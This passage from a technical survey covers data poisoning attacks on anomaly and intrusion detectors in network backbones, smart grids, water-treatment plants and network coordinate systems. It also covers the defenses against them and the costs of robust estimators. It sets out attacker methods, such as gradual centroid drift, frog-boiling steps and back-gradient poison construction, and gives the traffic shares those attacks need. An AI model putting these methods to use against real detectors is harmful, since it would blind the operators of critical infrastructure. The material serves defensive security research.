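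Several later methods tolerate more poisoned records for the same split of votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and uses each part in several models. For example, an operator could replace 50 models with 500, each trained on ten of 500 parts, so that every model still sees a fiftieth of the data. A planted record then reaches ten models. If the vote is 400 to 100 and the dissenting models are evenly spread, only eight of those ten vote for the leading class, so the record can narrow the lead by 16 votes, rather than the 20 possible if all ten did. The prediction survives 18 insertions, compared with 14 for the 40 to 10 vote, but the operator has to train ten times as many models.

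*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds how many predictions in a set the same poisoned data can change. The guarantees described so far treat each input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for every one. Suppose five models classify three inputs by votes of 3 to 2, and each training record reaches only one model. Models 1, 2 and 3 are the majority on input A, models 1, 4 and 5 on B, and models 2, 3 and 4 on C. One planted record could change any of the three predictions, but it can change two at most, because no model is in all three majorities. Chen and colleagues compute the maximum with integer programming. They also propose hash bagging, which replaces random draws with a fixed rule that controls how many models each record can reach.

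### Alarms instead of class labels

Levine and Feizi's proof also applies to detectors trained on unlabelled data, because it depends only on the votes and not on training labels. Each model learns what is normal from its own part of the training data, sets its own threshold and votes "alarm" or "no alarm".

The operator can also choose how many votes trigger an alarm. If a of k models flag an attack and the rule requires q votes, the attack still triggers an alarm after a − q insertions. If 40 of 50 models flag it, the ensemble still detects it after 15 insertions at q = 25 and after 30 at q = 10. But a low q makes availability attacks easier. If three models already flag a harmless record, a false alarm requires misleading 22 more models at q = 25, but only seven at q = 10.

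The guarantee disappears if the models share a threshold computed from all the training scores, because every planted record then affects it. Averaging the scores is also risky. A Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so one poisoned model with a tiny estimated variance can push the average above any threshold and cause constant false alarms. A median of the scores avoids this for the same reason that a majority vote does.

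A bigger problem is the amount of data. If each model needs five windows per link, as Hubert and colleagues recommend for robust covariance, a week of Abilene traffic is enough for only seven models with 288 windows each. Even a unanimous vote of seven can withstand only three inserted windows. Thresholds are also hard to set, because 288 windows contain too few extreme values to estimate the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate without assuming a distribution. An attacker on a backbone often alters half of the existing windows in a week instead of inserting new ones, so chaff would reach all seven models.

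Splitting the week by day would work better against this attacker. Each part again has 288 windows, and a window's part depends on its time, which chaff can't change. An attacker who poisons every window on three days, or 43% of the windows, still corrupts only three models, and the other four can outvote them if they all flag the attack. However, a model trained on a Sunday may raise alarms on an ordinary Monday morning. Chaff sent every day defeats the scheme. In 2008, Cretu and colleagues used a related idea to clean training data. They trained models on successive time slices and had them vote on which records to discard.

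The isolation forest, which did well in Ozbek and colleagues' tests on water-treatment data, has no such guarantee. When 1% of the training records are poisoned, only about 8% of its 256-record samples contain no poison, so its stability can't come from a majority of clean trees. A more likely reason is that each tree receives only two or three poisoned records on average. A cluster that is dense in the full data is sparse in such a sample, so the tree can still separate it easily from the rest. A larger share of poison would weaken this effect.

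### An ensemble for detecting electricity theft

Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, tested ensembles on half-hourly smart-meter readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months. They simulated theft by altering readings in six ways, such as reporting a fixed fraction of the true consumption or zero during certain hours. To poison the data, they labelled the altered readings as honest for 10%, 20% or 30% of customers. This imitates a utility whose training data includes the records of thieves it hasn't caught.

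The two ensembles use the same three neural networks. One is an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct honest readings and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The others are a recurrent network and a feedforward network, both trained as classifiers on labelled readings. The averaging ensemble runs the three networks side by side and combines their outputs. The sequential ensemble connects their layers in a chain and trains the whole chain on labelled data.

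| | Thefts caught, clean | Thefts caught, 30% poison | False alarms, clean | False alarms, 30% poison | AUC, clean | AUC, 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 94.1% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 18.4% | 0.940 | 0.803 |
| Averaging ensemble | 94.6% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 17.8% | 0.946 | 0.814 |
| Sequential ensemble | 95.2% | 92.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 0.974 | 0.920 |

Averaging the three networks gave almost no protection because all of them had learned from the same poisoned records, so there was no clean majority to correct the others.

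The sequential ensemble did much better. Takiddin and colleagues summarise its loss as 1 to 3%, but that is only the drop in the share of thefts caught. Its false alarm rate doubled, and its AUC fell by 0.054. If 1% of readings were theft, genuine alarms would fall from 25% to 14% of all alarms, so the utility would investigate about twice as many honest customers for each thief.

This result also provides little evidence about voting, because the sequential ensemble is one deep network with no independent models to outvote a poisoned one. Takiddin and colleagues attribute its stability to the chain extracting more distinctive features. Access to labels can't be the whole explanation, since the recurrent and feedforward classifiers also had labels and each caught about 14 or 15 percentage points fewer thefts at 30% poison.

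Their data preparation may have made the task easier. For detectors trained with labels, they added synthetic records to balance the two classes before splitting the data into training and test sets, so a synthetic record in the training set could closely resemble a real one in the test set. The simulated attacker also didn't choose which labels to change based on how much damage each change would do, so a utility facing organised theft should expect a loss larger than 3%.

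## Poison that looks like normal data

The defenses in the previous sections work best against poison that stands apart from the normal data or reaches only a few models in an ensemble. An attacker can instead use inlier poison, which lies among the normal data, so no single record stands out. A high breakdown point guarantees that the resulting error stays finite, but no estimator removes all of it, and it can accumulate if the detector keeps retraining.

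### Two clean distributions behind one training set

Suppose the clean values of a feature are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the attacker controls 10% of the training data. The clean mean could be 0, with density f₁, or δ, with density f₂. If it is 0, the attacker can add poison wherever f₂ is higher than f₁, in exactly the amounts needed to make up the difference. If it is δ, the attacker can do the same wherever f₁ is higher. Either way, the training data end up with the density

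0.9 × max(f₁(x), f₂(x)).

The fraction of the training data that the attacker can poison limits how far apart the two means can be. The area under max(f₁, f₂) is 1 + V, where V is the total variation distance, the area by which one density exceeds the other. The training data's density must integrate to 1, so the largest possible V satisfies 0.9(1 + V) = 1, which gives V = 1/9. For a contamination fraction ε, the limit is V = ε/(1 − ε).

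Two normal distributions with means δ apart have V = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting V to 1/9 gives Φ(δ/2) = 0.556, so δ/2 = 0.14 and δ = 0.28.

An operator with this training set can't tell whether the clean mean is 0 or 0.28. Unlimited data would not help, nor would knowing that the clean values are normal and that exactly 10% of the records are poison. Any estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so its error must be at least 0.14 in one of them. An answer of 0.14, the midpoint, is off by exactly that much in either case.

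With 10% poison, the median never errs by more than 0.14. The density of the training data is symmetric about 0.14, so the median lies there. No other placement of the poison moves it further, because the attacker can at most put all the poison on one side of the median. Statisticians call the largest error that a given share of poison can cause the maximum bias. Huber showed in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median on normal data.

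| Contamination fraction | Largest gap between indistinguishable means | Error that no estimator can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.066 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 1.93 | 0.97 |

For comparison, the mean of 2,016 independent clean readings has a standard error of about 0.02. With 10% poison, the possible error is six times as large, and it doesn't shrink as the record grows.

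Deleting outliers would remove little of this poison. If the clean mean is 0, about 82% of the poison lies within two standard deviations of it, and less than 2% lies beyond three. The standard deviation of the whole training set rises only from 1 to 1.06.

Besides causing the small error of 0.14 in the centre, inlier poison can inflate the estimated spread. If all the poison sits at 1, one standard deviation above the clean mean, the scaled MAD rises from 1 to 1.14. A threshold at the median plus three scaled MADs rises from 3 to 3.57, while one at the mean plus three standard deviations rises only to 3.08. If the poison sat at 20 instead, the robust threshold would still be 3.57, but the mean-based one would be 20.2.

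### When errors accumulate

If the operator retrains from scratch each week on data with at most 10% poison, the median is never off by more than 0.14. The errors don't accumulate from week to week, but they can if the current model selects the next training set. For example, a detector might keep only records within two standard deviations of its current centre. Once that centre has moved to 0.14, the detector discards more clean records at the low end than at the high end, so the next median is 0.159. After a few more weeks, the median settles at 0.162.

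The additional error is small because 90% of the incoming data are clean and pull the centre back. An attacker who supplies most of the new data can move the centre much more easily. Nelson and Joseph (2006) analysed the extreme case for an online centroid detector, and Kloft and Laskov extended their analysis in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010).

The detector from the first section draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its data. Here it updates the mean after every record it accepts. The attacker knows the current mean and wants the detector to accept a particular attack outside the sphere. The best position for each poisoned record is on the sphere's surface, in the direction of the attack. A record further out would raise an alarm, and one anywhere else in the sphere would move the mean less in that direction.

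Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards the attack, measured in radii. An attack that starts four radii from the centre requires D = 3, because the sphere itself covers the last radius. If the detector began with n records and never drops any, the i-th poisoned record is one of n + i and moves the centre by 1/(n + i) radii. Adding up these steps gives

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

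so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) records. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, this is 19,086, and the exact sum requires only about ten more.

A detector with a fixed window of n records must remove something whenever it adds a record. In the simplest version, it removes a point equal to the current mean, so every poisoned record moves the centre by 1/n radii, no matter how many came before. The attacker then needs only nD records to move the centre D radii.

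| Distance to move the centre, in radii | Records needed if the detector keeps all data | Records needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Keeping all data therefore helps mainly against attacks that lie far from the normal data.

Kloft and Laskov examined other ways to choose which record to remove. Removing a random record gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest is no safer. Removing the new record's nearest neighbour preserves the variety of the old data, but in simulations with 100 records, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned records. It moved about as slowly as when the detector kept all data if there were few features, but faster than under the simplest rule if there were many.

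### The share of traffic an attacker needs

So far the attacker has supplied every new record. On a busy server, most new records come from other people. Kloft and Laskov therefore let each arriving record be poison with probability ε and otherwise a normal record. A poisoned record moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. Normal records are centred on the original mean, so on average each one moves the centre back by D/n. The centre stops advancing when the two effects balance:

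ε = (1 − ε)D, or D = ε/(1 − ε).

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can thus move the centre by 0.11 radii on average, no matter how long the campaign lasts. Turned around, the formula gives the critical share for an attack that requires a displacement D:

ε = D/(1 + D).

For D = 3, the critical share is 75%. The limit applies to the average displacement, so random variation might let an attacker succeed with a slightly smaller share if the window is small. The variation disappears as the window grows.

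A robust centre would reduce the maximum shift an attacker can cause, but not to zero. For a single normally distributed feature and a radius of three standard deviations, an attacker with 10% of the traffic can eventually move the mean by 0.33 standard deviations and the median by 0.14.

These limits assume that the detector accepts every normal record. In practice, as the sphere moves, some normal records on the far side fall outside it. The detector then discards them, and the pull back towards the original mean weakens. Kloft and Laskov address this with a limit α on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the system restores a safe model and stops learning for a while. With this check, the expected displacement is at most

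(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)).

For ε = 10% and α = 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

They tested the theory on 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 kinds, generated with the penetration-testing tool Metasploit. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences in it, and they set its radius to allow a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere, which gives critical shares between 5.5% and 15.2%. For one exploit against Microsoft's web server, the calculated share was 15.2%. In a simulation, this attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

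The prediction was therefore accurate, but the amount of protection depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov point out that attacking a highly visible site may not be worth the traffic required. On a server with 2,000 legitimate requests a day, however, 358 extra requests are enough to make up 15.2% of the traffic. Keeping all old data would add little protection here, because such short displacements need almost as few records as they do with a fixed window.

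### Small lies within a filter's threshold

An outlier filter has a similar weakness if it compares new data with the data it recently accepted. *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, by Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, demonstrated this on a network coordinate system, which assigns each computer a position so that the distance between two positions predicts the delay between those computers. Each computer regularly requests the positions of some of its peers, measures the delay to them and adjusts its own position.

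A malicious peer can report a false position, so Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed a filter based on Mahalanobis distance. It rejects any report that deviates too much from earlier reports or changes too quickly. The filter adds the reports it accepts to the history it uses to check later ones.

Chan-Tin and colleagues tested the filter on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. Each time a victim asked an attacker for its position, the attacker reported one slightly closer to a distant target. In the main test, each step was equivalent to 2 milliseconds of delay, small enough to stay within the filter's threshold. The Boiling Frog attack on the backbone detector uses the same idea. Clients in federated learning can similarly shift a shared model by small coordinated amounts.

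Without attackers, the median error of the predicted delays was 11%. When 5% of the computers were attackers, the error reached 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours. The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with another of the researchers' tests, in which 11% of the computers were attackers taking the same 2-millisecond steps and had no visible effect for four hours. The long-term damage is better supported, since the error was also above 50% in a separate measurement with 5% attackers after 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours).

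By comparison, when 11% of the computers reported random positions and there was no filter, the error stayed between 20% and 23%. Small, consistent false reports that passed the filter eventually did more damage than large ones with no filter. In another test, attackers made up 6% of the computers and split the network into two clusters.

The centroid calculation would limit an attacker with 5% of the data to 0.05 radii, provided that honest data stay centred on the same place. In a coordinate system, honest computers adjust their positions and then report them to others, so their reports can drift too. The filter's history drifts with them, and the filter may then accept a wider range of positions.

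### Gradual poison in industrial plants

An autoencoder has no single centre for an attacker to shift. Autoencoders that monitor industrial plants typically raise an alarm only when the reconstruction error stays high for several readings in a row. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied whether gradual poisoning could still defeat such a detector.

The attacker controls a sensor, such as one that measures the water level in a tank, and wants it to report a low level while the tank is full, so that the plant's controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. The detector receives the same false readings as the controller, and the operator retrains the detector on new readings that raised no alarm. The attacker also knows the detector's weights and training schedule.

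Kravchik and Shabtai gave this attacker two ways to construct the poison:

- **Interpolation** starts with a normal signal and moves halfway towards the planned attack. If the result would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the attacker adds it to the training data, lets the detector retrain and moves closer.
- **Back-gradient optimisation** calculates how changing the poison would affect the detector's error on the planned attack. It does this by undoing the training updates one at a time and adding up the poison's effect on each.

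They then tried to poison the detector so that it would miss ten attacks on SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, but the poisoning failed in all ten cases. They concluded that neural detectors for physical processes are more robust to poisoning than those for malware or images.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai had to qualify that conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021). They repeated the test with seven of the ten attacks, all involving false water levels, and this time they could hide most of them. The 2022 follow-up by Kravchik and colleagues gives the results for detectors that reconstruct input sequences of different lengths.

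| Sequence length | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Poison sequences needed | Attacks hidden by back-gradient optimisation | Poison sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

Longer sequences made the detector harder to poison, probably because each false reading has to fit with more of the readings around it. A lower alarm threshold also helped. For one attack, which lowers the reported water level by a millimetre a second, the experimenters halved the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1. Both poisoning methods then failed to hide the attack at every sequence length except 2. At 0.2, one or two poison sequences were enough to hide it at any length.

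The earlier detector may have seemed more robust partly because its tests made poisoning harder. In 2020, the researchers did not know the true sensor readings during the recorded attacks, so they built the initial poison from the attack recordings. In the later studies, they simulated attacks on clean recordings, where they knew the true readings, and modelled only the three or four signals each attack affected. Either change could have made poisoning easier.

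A failure in the later tests also means only that the method found no solution within 300 iterations. On synthetic signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time they could hide any attack that the network's output layer could reproduce. Many of these tests required several times as much poison as original training data. That is far more than a 10% share, but an attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of its new readings.

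The synthetic tests also showed that attacks are easier to hide when their readings stay in the normal range. The signals were waves between −0.5 and 0.5. At the lowest point of a wave, back-gradient optimisation could hide a false reading 0.6 to 0.9 above the true one, depending on the sequence length. At the highest point, where the false reading leaves the normal range, it could hide one only 0.3 to 0.4 above. Part of this difference comes from the output layer, which can't produce values above 1.

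Tests on recorded data may overstate the danger in a working plant, where the controller reacts to the false readings and its reaction can reveal the poison or weaken the later attack. In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues therefore also tried interpolation on a simulated chemical plant and reported that this feedback makes poisoning harder.

### Limits, trusted data and false alarm checks

An operator can limit how far a model may change at each retraining. This slows an attacker, but the steps still add up. If the centre of a web detector may move by only 0.01 radii a week, an attack 0.18 radii outside the sphere takes at least 18 weeks to hide. A larger training window has a similar effect, because each record moves the centre less. To stop the attack, the operator would have to limit the model's total distance from a trusted older version, but the detector could then no longer follow legitimate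 changes beyond that distance.

Trusted reference data let an operator test a new model on records the attacker could not influence. The operator could apply the idea behind Reject On Negative Impact to whole models, rejecting any that does noticeably worse than its predecessor on verified normal records and known attacks. This would catch poison that hides a known attack, but might miss poison that hides a new one.

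Trusted data can also be expensive. For network coordinates, Kaafar and others proposed using trusted "surveyor" computers and estimated that these would have to make up about 10% of the network to resist attackers who report random positions. Chan-Tin and colleagues expect the filter in that scheme to fail against small steps as well, though they did not test it. They argue that the system needs a way to verify reported positions and delays. In a plant, a second sensor could serve as a check, but Kravchik and colleagues warn that redundant sensors protect against faults, not targeted attacks. An attacker who can reach one sensor can often reach the others because they tend to be in the same place and come from the same supplier.

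The false alarm check that Kloft and Laskov propose takes less work. The operator holds back new data, for example for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate, and updates the model only if the rate is low. This keeps the detector from discarding too many normal records as its centre moves, so the limit on the attacker's progress still holds. The check doesn't stop an attacker whose share of the traffic exceeds the critical share. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation with a 0.5% limit on false alarms, the attacker with 16% of the traffic still succeeded.

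An attacker can also design poison to pass such a check. Both poisoning methods for autoencoders test the retrained detector on clean data and, if it raises false alarms, add clean sequences to the poison until the alarms stop. A different attacker might want the check to fail, and could send unusual but harmless traffic to push up the false alarm rate. The operator would then stop updating the model while legitimate traffic continued to change.

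## What tolerance costs when the training data are clean

A tolerant detector has drawbacks even when nobody has poisoned its training data. A high ν pushes clean records outside the boundary of a one-class SVM, and partition voting leaves each model with fewer records to learn from. Robust estimators extract less information from clean data than ordinary ones do, and they give less weight to rare behaviour even when it is legitimate.

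### Statistical efficiency

An estimate varies from one training sample to the next, even if the samples come from the same source. An estimator's efficiency is the variance of the best estimator divided by its own variance, usually calculated for large samples of normally distributed data. For such data, the best estimator of the centre is the mean, which has variance σ²/n for n readings that each have variance σ².

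For large samples, the variance of each of the other estimators is the average square of its influence function, divided by n. On normal data, the influence function of the median is always +1.25σ or −1.25σ, so the median's variance is 1.57σ²/n and its efficiency is 1/1.57, or 64%. An operator who uses the median therefore needs about 1,571 readings to match the precision of the mean of 1,000 readings.

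The scaled MAD has an influence of 1.17σ in either direction and a variance of 1.36σ²/n. The standard deviation has a variance of 0.5σ²/n, so the MAD is only 37% as efficient and needs 2.7 times as many readings to be as precise.

The efficiency of the MCD depends on the number of features p and the subset size h. For the centre, it equals the probability that a chi-square variable with p + 2 degrees of freedom falls below the h/n quantile of the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. For the variances, it follows from a formula Croux and Haesbroeck derived in 1999.

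| Features | Centre, h = 50% | Variances, h = 50% | Centre, h = 75% | Variances, h = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 6% | 40% | 26% |
| 10 | 33% | 21% | 60% | 46% |
| 54 | 42% | 35% | 69% | 62% |

With two features and h set to half the data, the raw MCD needs about 16 times as many records as the ordinary covariance matrix to estimate a variance equally well. The usual reweighting step recovers much of this loss, raising the efficiency for variances to about 45% with two features and 82% with ten.

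A high breakdown point doesn't always reduce efficiency this much. Qn, a measure of spread that Rousseeuw and Croux proposed in 1993, is computed from the distances between pairs of readings. It has the same breakdown point as the MAD, one half, but an efficiency of 82%. Estimates of the centre that use Huber's or Tukey's functions lose only about 5% in efficiency.

### How noise in the estimates reaches the alarms

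Suppose an operator trains on 100 independent, normally distributed readings and sets the threshold at the centre plus three times the spread. If the operator knew the true mean and standard deviation, 0.135% of normal readings would exceed the threshold, or 2.7 in a week of 2,016 windows. When the operator estimates the centre and spread from the readings, the threshold has a variance of (1 + 9 × 0.5)σ²/n = 5.5σ²/n with the mean and standard deviation, and (1.57 + 9 × 1.36)σ²/n = 13.8σ²/n with the median and MAD.

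| Trained on 100 clean readings | Mean and standard deviation | Median and scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the threshold | 0.23σ | 0.37σ |
| Average false alarms per week | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| False alarms per week in the unluckiest 5% of training samples | 9 or more | 17 or more |
| Chance of missing an attack that reaches 3.5σ | 2% | 9% |

The noise causes both false alarms and missed attacks. It also raises the average number of false alarms, because a threshold that is too low adds more of them than one that is too high by the same amount removes.

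With 2,016 independent training readings, both methods average about 2.8 false alarms a week, so efficiency hardly matters for a single link with a long record. It matters more when a detector has many features, retrains on a short window or splits its data among many models. Neighbouring windows of real traffic resemble each other, so a week of traffic contains less information than 2,016 independent readings.

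### Rare but legitimate behaviour

More data doesn't help with events that a robust estimator discounts. Suppose a link's traffic is normally distributed in 90% of windows, and a nightly backup lifts it to eight standard deviations above the usual mean in the other 10%. The ordinary threshold, three standard deviations above the mean of all readings, is then at 8.5 on the same scale, and the backup raises no alarm. The threshold based on the median and MAD is at 3.6, so every backup window raises an alarm, about 200 a week.

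An attacker could have produced the same training data by planting those readings, so the robust method can't tell the backup from poison without further information. The ordinary threshold, however, would miss any attack that stays below 8.5. An operator who recognises the backup can train a separate model for those hours, but this doesn't help with events nobody has identified.

ANTIDOTE's slightly lower AUC on clean Abilene traffic may understate this cost, because the false alarm count left out many unusual windows.

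### Thresholds learned from smart meters

*Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) measured the increase in false alarms from robust thresholds. Its detector checks the meters of 200 homes for false consumption reports. Each day it computes the ratio of the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean of the reported consumption. This ratio is stable when homes use more or less power together and shifts when some meters report false values. The detector adds up recent deviations beyond a safety margin and raises an alarm when the sum crosses an upper or lower threshold.

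A program learns the upper threshold by finding the value that minimizes the total loss over the positive sums from the training period. Each sum's loss depends on its distance s from that value. The program learns the lower threshold from the negative sums in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared absolute, squared, Huber and Cauchy losses. Under the Cauchy loss, a sum's influence is β²s/(β² + s²), which peaks at s = β and then falls towards zero. The weighted versions give a sum a different weight depending on which side of the candidate threshold it lies.

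The training data came from 2014 and 2015 and were poisoned in two ways. One attacker made 20% to 70% of the meters report false values for three months. Readings that were too low widened both thresholds, because they lowered the expected ratio for those dates and so made the same dates in the unpoisoned year look too high. The other attacker had access to the stored sums and used the gradient of the original loss function to choose which ones to change.

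In each reported comparison, undetected attacks cost the utility no more with the Cauchy loss than with the alternatives, and often less. The next table gives the average number of days between false alarms in 2016. The researchers assign a value of 364 to a year with a single false alarm.

| Loss function | Clean training data | Poisoned meters | Many poisoned sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, weighted | 364 | 334 | 340 |
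| Squared, weighted | 364 | 365 | 364 |
| Huber, weighted | 364 | 314 | 304 |
| Cauchy, weighted | 45.5 | 115 | 258 |
| Huber, unweighted | 45.5 | 253 | 258 |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 45.5 | 104 | 258 |

With clean data, the Cauchy loss led to about eight false alarms a year instead of one. Poisoning made false alarms rarer because it widened the thresholds. The extra alarms probably have the same cause as in the backup example. The program learns its thresholds from unusual days, and the Cauchy loss gives the most unusual of these very little influence. In clean data, those days are legitimate, so the thresholds should be wide enough to include them.

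This drawback appeared even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues weighted false alarms at 0.7 and missed attacks at 0.3 when tuning the losses. The weighted Huber loss avoided it on clean data, but never protected the utility better than the weighted Cauchy loss did.

### Eleven detectors on a water-treatment testbed

Ozbek and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of clean and contaminated training. Their SWaT data consist of 449,919 records with 44 features, and 12% of the records come from attacks. They contaminated the normal training records in three ways:

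- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack records.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records closest to the mean of the clean data.
- **Feature noise** adds random noise to existing normal records, with a standard deviation of 0.15 times that of each feature.

The tests used budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set, with three random seeds for each. The table lists each detector's largest drop in F1 across the twelve conditions. The last column is the clean score minus that drop.

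| Detector | Clean F1 | Attacks missed, clean | Largest loss in F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.75 |
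| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| MCD | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.60 |

Ozbek and colleagues conclude that clean performance alone can't predict robustness. In their results, detectors that scored better on clean data tended to be less robust. The five detectors with the best clean scores each lost at least 0.30, while none of the other six lost more than 0.19, and the rank correlation between clean score and loss is 0.75. This is partly because a detector with a high score has more to lose, and eleven detectors on one data set can't establish a general rule. Even so, the results are a good reason not to choose a detector by its clean score.

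Random injection did most of its damage at small budgets. At a budget of 1%, F1 fell to about 0.34 for nearest neighbours, 0.31 for the angle-based detector and 0.44 for the recurrent autoencoder. Larger budgets barely lowered the recurrent autoencoder's score further, while the plain autoencoder's score declined gradually to a low of 0.57 at 10%. The lowest scores, around 0.20, are no better than the 0.22 a detector would get by flagging every record.

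Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low budgets but severe at 10% for the local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and the angle-based detector. At that budget, it used about 72% of the attack records available for training, so the records it chose overlapped heavily with those chosen by random injection. Feature noise had little effect at any level.

The MCD is the only detector in the comparison built on a classical high-breakdown estimator, yet it had the lowest clean score and lost more than ordinary PCA. Judging from its error rates, about a fifth of its alarms on clean data were false, compared with 1% or 2% for PCA. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ozbek and colleagues tuned PCA but ran the MCD with default settings on a sample of 50,000 records. In addition, many SWaT features are pump and valve settings with repeated values, which the MCD is known to handle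 poorly.

### Premiums in other data sets

Comparing a detector with a more tolerant version of itself isolates the effect of tolerance more cleanly. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) tested six neural detectors on training data containing 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% attack records. They included a plain autoencoder and DUAD, an autoencoder that repeatedly clusters its training data and keeps only the part it classifies as normal. The table gives the average F1 of these two detectors, in percent, over 20 runs.

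| Data set | Autoencoder, clean | DUAD, clean | Autoencoder, 12% | DUAD, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 1999 | 93.8 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| NSL-KDD | 94.1 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 91.5 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |

With clean training data, tolerance lowered performance by 2.4 points on NSL-KDD and not at all on the other two data sets. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the newest and hardest of the three, it also gave almost no protection against poisoning. Both the loss and the protection depend on the data, so an operator would have to measure them on their own data.

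Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, tested time-series detectors with synthetic anomalies in up to 25% of the training time steps. They scored each detector from 0 to 100 with VUS-PR, which combines the share of anomalies caught and the share of alarms that are genuine over all thresholds. On SWaT, a recurrent autoencoder scored 46.8 with clean data and 47.0 with 25% contamination. By contrast, a similar kind of detector in Ozbek and colleagues' study lost half its F1 at a budget of 1%.

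The most likely explanation is the type of contamination. Park and colleagues shifted a fifth of the variables by about three standard deviations, which may not resemble the attacks in the test set. Ozbek and colleagues injected records of the same attacks they later used for testing. The scoring methods also differ. After contamination, the score of COMET, a detector that compares new data with stored prototypes of normal patterns, rose from 66.5 to 70.0 on SWaT and fell from 22.3 to 19.3 on telemetry from a Mars rover. The experiments used a single random seed, so small changes in either direction mean little.

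### Correcting the scores afterwards

An operator who can't retrain a detector, perhaps because a supplier keeps the model secret, can still adjust its scores. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, propose a method called EPHAD that needs neither the training data nor an estimate of the contamination fraction. If s(x) is the detector's score for how normal a record looks, and T(x) is a second opinion from another source, the adjusted score is

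s(x) + T(x)/β.

A small β gives more weight to the second opinion, which could come from a pretrained image model, expert knowledge or the local outlier factor computed on the new records. For example, suppose a contaminated detector scores an attack at −1 and a normal record at −1.2, so the attack looks more normal. If the second opinion is −3 for the attack and 0 for the normal record, a β of 2 changes the scores to −2.5 and −1.2, which restores the right order.

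Patra and Ben Taieb prove when the adjustment brings the detector's learned distribution closer to that of normal data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average of T(x)/β over normal records must exceed log Z, where Z is the average of exp(T(x)/β) over the learned distribution.

This condition also implies that the adjustment can do harm when the training data are clean. If the detector has learned the normal distribution perfectly, both averages cover the same records. By Jensen's inequality, the average of T(x)/β then can't exceed log Z, so the adjustment can't improve the match, and any second opinion that varies among normal records makes it worse. Real detectors are imperfect even with clean training data, so a good second opinion may still help them.

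The method addresses contamination the operator failed to notice, not an attacker who knows about the adjustment. If the second assessment uses the local outlier factor of the new records, an attacker could send many similar attacks at once, which would form a dense group and receive normal scores.

### Accidental contamination and deliberate poison

Most of these measurements concern accidental contamination. Ozbek et al., Nkashama et al. and Park et al. all added anomalies without optimising them against a detector, so an attacker might cause a larger loss than their tests found.

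The gradient attack on the smart-meter thresholds is closer to deliberate poisoning, but it derives its targets from the original loss function. An attacker who knew the utility had switched to the Cauchy loss would try to keep each altered sum about β away from the learned threshold, where the sum has the most influence.

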